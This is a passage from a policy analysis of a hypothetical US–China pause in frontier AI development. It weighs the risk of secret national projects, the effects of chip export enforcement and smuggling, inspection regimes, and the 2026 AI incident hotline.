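The United States could also cheat. An intelligence agency or the military might continue development in secret, whether or not the officials who negotiated the pause knew. If China paused while eight months behind, and a secret American project advanced at half speed for a year, China would end up 14 months behind. The United States also has several times as much compute as China, so an American project could more easily take 50,000 chips without leaving an obvious gap. China would therefore need inspections at least as much as the United States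 would, which gives the two governments some common ground. But both might plan to cheat, and so agree on inspections too weak to catch either of them.

A lead in months may be the wrong thing to measure. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026), recorded before the November export rules, the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby argues that a gap of three to six months matters less than how quickly a country puts AI to use in its companies and armed forces. His guest, Chris McGuire, agrees that speed of adoption matters, but thinks no country could make up for a gap of 18 to 24 months that way. If Mallaby is right, losing three months of lead in a broken pause would do little harm.

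That depends on whether full recursive self-improvement would give the leader a decisive advantage or take effect gradually, which Rhodium Group describes as the central uncertainty. If the advantage would be decisive, a secret project that reached full recursive self-improvement a month before anyone else could matter more than all the months in the table.

### What strict enforcement would add

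Chip controls could increase *L* by slowing China before a pause and lower *s* by leaving fewer chips for a secret project. Rhodium Group's December 2026 scenarios give an idea of how much. They compare compute installed in the United States with all compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

In one scenario, the US cracks down on smuggling and remote access and allows no H200 sales, which would raise its advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. In the other, transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through the largest US cloud companies.

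| Scenario | US advantage in 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The scenarios assume that enforcement works, so they show the benefit of success but give little indication of how likely it is. Their results also depend increasingly on how much Chinese factories produce. In 2030, strict enforcement gives the United States more than three times the advantage it would have under the transactional approach if China's production grows slowly, but less than twice the advantage if it grows quickly.

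Twice the advantage in compute does not mean twice the lead. In an August 2026 report for the same firm, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rated the United States and its partners dominant in chips and cloud computing but only at parity with China in AI models. A rough conversion uses the same growth rates as before. If progress is almost 14-fold a year, halving China's compute sets it back by:

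log 2 ÷ log 13.8 ≈ 0.26 years ≈ 3 months

That would raise a three-month lead to about six months. The six-month figure is probably an overestimate, because Chinese developers could protect their most important training runs and cut back on other uses.

In the worst case in the table, the United States starts with a three-month lead, China cheats at half speed, and China ends up three months ahead. Raising the initial lead to six months through enforcement would bring the two countries level, and so would using inspections to stop the cheating after six months. Doing both would leave the United States three months ahead. On these figures, neither measure alone is enough to preserve a US lead.

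China's total compute is also a poor guide to how safe a pause would be. In the transactional scenario China has more compute, but more of it is held by American companies that could switch it off the day a pause began. A 12-fold American advantage could be less reassuring if China's remaining chips were mostly smuggled or made by Huawei.

### New chips and chips already in China

Licences, prosecutions and location checks can reduce the flow of new chips into China, but foreign inspectors can examine the chips already there only with Beijing's permission.

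If smuggling continued through 2026 at Epoch AI's central rate of 480,000 H100e a year, the smuggled stock would be about 1.14 million H100e at the start of 2027. The table shows what it would be two years later under different levels of enforcement, ignoring chips that fail.

| Effect of enforcement from January 2027 | Smuggled stock at the end of 2028 | Share needed for a secret site with 111,000 H100e |
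|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 million H100e | 5% |
| Smuggling falls by half | 1.6 million H100e | 7% |
| Smuggling stops completely | 1.14 million H100e | 10% |

Even perfect enforcement would leave ten times as many smuggled chips as the larger of the two hypothetical projects would need. But it would make the project somewhat harder to supply and, more importantly, stop the number of smuggled chips from growing while the two governments negotiated.

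An agreement without enforcement would have the opposite weakness. If China declared 90 per cent of the 1.14 million H100e and inspectors monitored them, about 114,000 would remain hidden. Continued smuggling of 40,000 a month would double that hidden stock in less than three months.

### Whether to close the leaks or negotiate first

McGuire helped run the chip controls at the National Security Council under President Biden. He says in the podcast that officials chose the controls over offering China joint management of AI because they considered joint management "profoundly more risky" than a large American advantage and doubted that Beijing would negotiate in good faith. He says Chinese officials see arms control as a tool the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

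He also expects the controls to become more effective over time. As training runs grow, he thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough compute to finish a frontier run in a reasonable time, as long as the United States doesn't supply it. On this view, the United States should close the leaks now and would be in a stronger position to negotiate later.

But the controls become more effective only while frontier AI keeps advancing, and a pause would stop that. McGuire's argument is therefore a reason to delay a pause by a year or two. Anyone who agrees with Amodei that dangerous AI could be 6 to 12 months away would consider that delay very risky.

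Mallaby supported the controls in 2022 but now has doubts. He thinks the United States had to choose between countering a China with powerful AI and stopping the spread of powerful AI to terrorists and rogue states, and that by treating China as the enemy, it lost a possible partner in stopping that spread. On a visit to China in 2026, he found academics and company leaders seriously debating how to keep AI in line with human intentions. Their debate is evidence of interest in safety, but they do not decide whether foreign inspectors can enter a Chinese data centre.

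The podcaster Nathan Labenz goes further. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, recorded shortly before the September summit, he proposes trading chips, and perhaps some chipmaking knowledge, for Chinese expertise in solar energy, batteries and robotics. He accepts that controls help the United States keep its lead "for a bit longer", but expects any delay to be short. (Anthropic, whose China policy he criticises, sponsors his show.)

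Labenz's best argument for a pause is that if the two countries develop AI on completely different hardware and software, neither can be confident about what the other can do. Inspectors who knew Nvidia's chips well would have more trouble judging a data centre full of unfamiliar Chinese ones. But selling China more chips would also leave more available to anyone who broke the pause, so his proposal would have to include a register of where the chips went. He also suggests stating clearly that the chip rules do not restrict joint research on AI safety, which would concede almost nothing.

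The dispute is harder to resolve for rented chips than for smuggled ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, suggested in May that the United States might have left cloud access unregulated for a strategic purpose, because this let the government see what Chinese companies were doing and threaten to cut them off later. McGuire acknowledges the same advantage, but Mallaby asks how an American cloud company would know which customers to cut off if they used front companies. The November rules gave up some of this leverage in return for slowing China sooner, and they may increase demand for smuggled chips, which the United States can neither monitor nor shut off.

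Cracking down on smuggling involves no such trade-off. Smuggled chips give Washington no leverage, and it can prosecute American exporters and inspect buyers in Malaysia without Beijing's consent. Rhodium Group also considers closing the back doors a precondition for a coherent policy in both of its scenarios. There is little reason to delay this work until talks succeed, or to delay talks until it is finished, since enforcement will not bring the existing stock of chips under inspection. The United States could, however, offer to relax its limits on renting and legal sales in exchange for a declaration of China's chips.

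### The September hotline

Recent diplomacy gives some evidence on whether the United States can tighten controls and negotiate at the same time. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House and China's State Council published almost identical wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), except that the American version calls the technology "super intelligence". Amodei welcomed the channel in a footnote to his November essay.

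ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that the Chinese statement was light on details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that each country should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after one was sent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

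Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced its new chip rules. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The disputes over chips remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

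This counts against the claim that tighter controls make any agreement on AI impossible. It is much weaker evidence about a pause. A hotline does not require either country to stop anything or reveal where its chips are, and outsiders have no obvious way to check whether a human approved a military decision. McGuire gives a similar example from the Cold War, when the United States quietly cooperated with Moscow on locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because both governments wanted to keep control of their own arsenals. Declaring smuggled chips would be much harder for Beijing, since it would expose something China might prefer to keep secret.

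The hotline could still be useful in a pause. If American analysts saw unexplained cooling equipment at a Chinese industrial site, officials would already have a way to ask about it, which could shorten *D* by weeks. A better test of Beijing's willingness would be a confidential exchange of lists of large data centres, one of the early steps Scher and colleagues propose. Trump and Xi could discuss it in mid-December, when they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.
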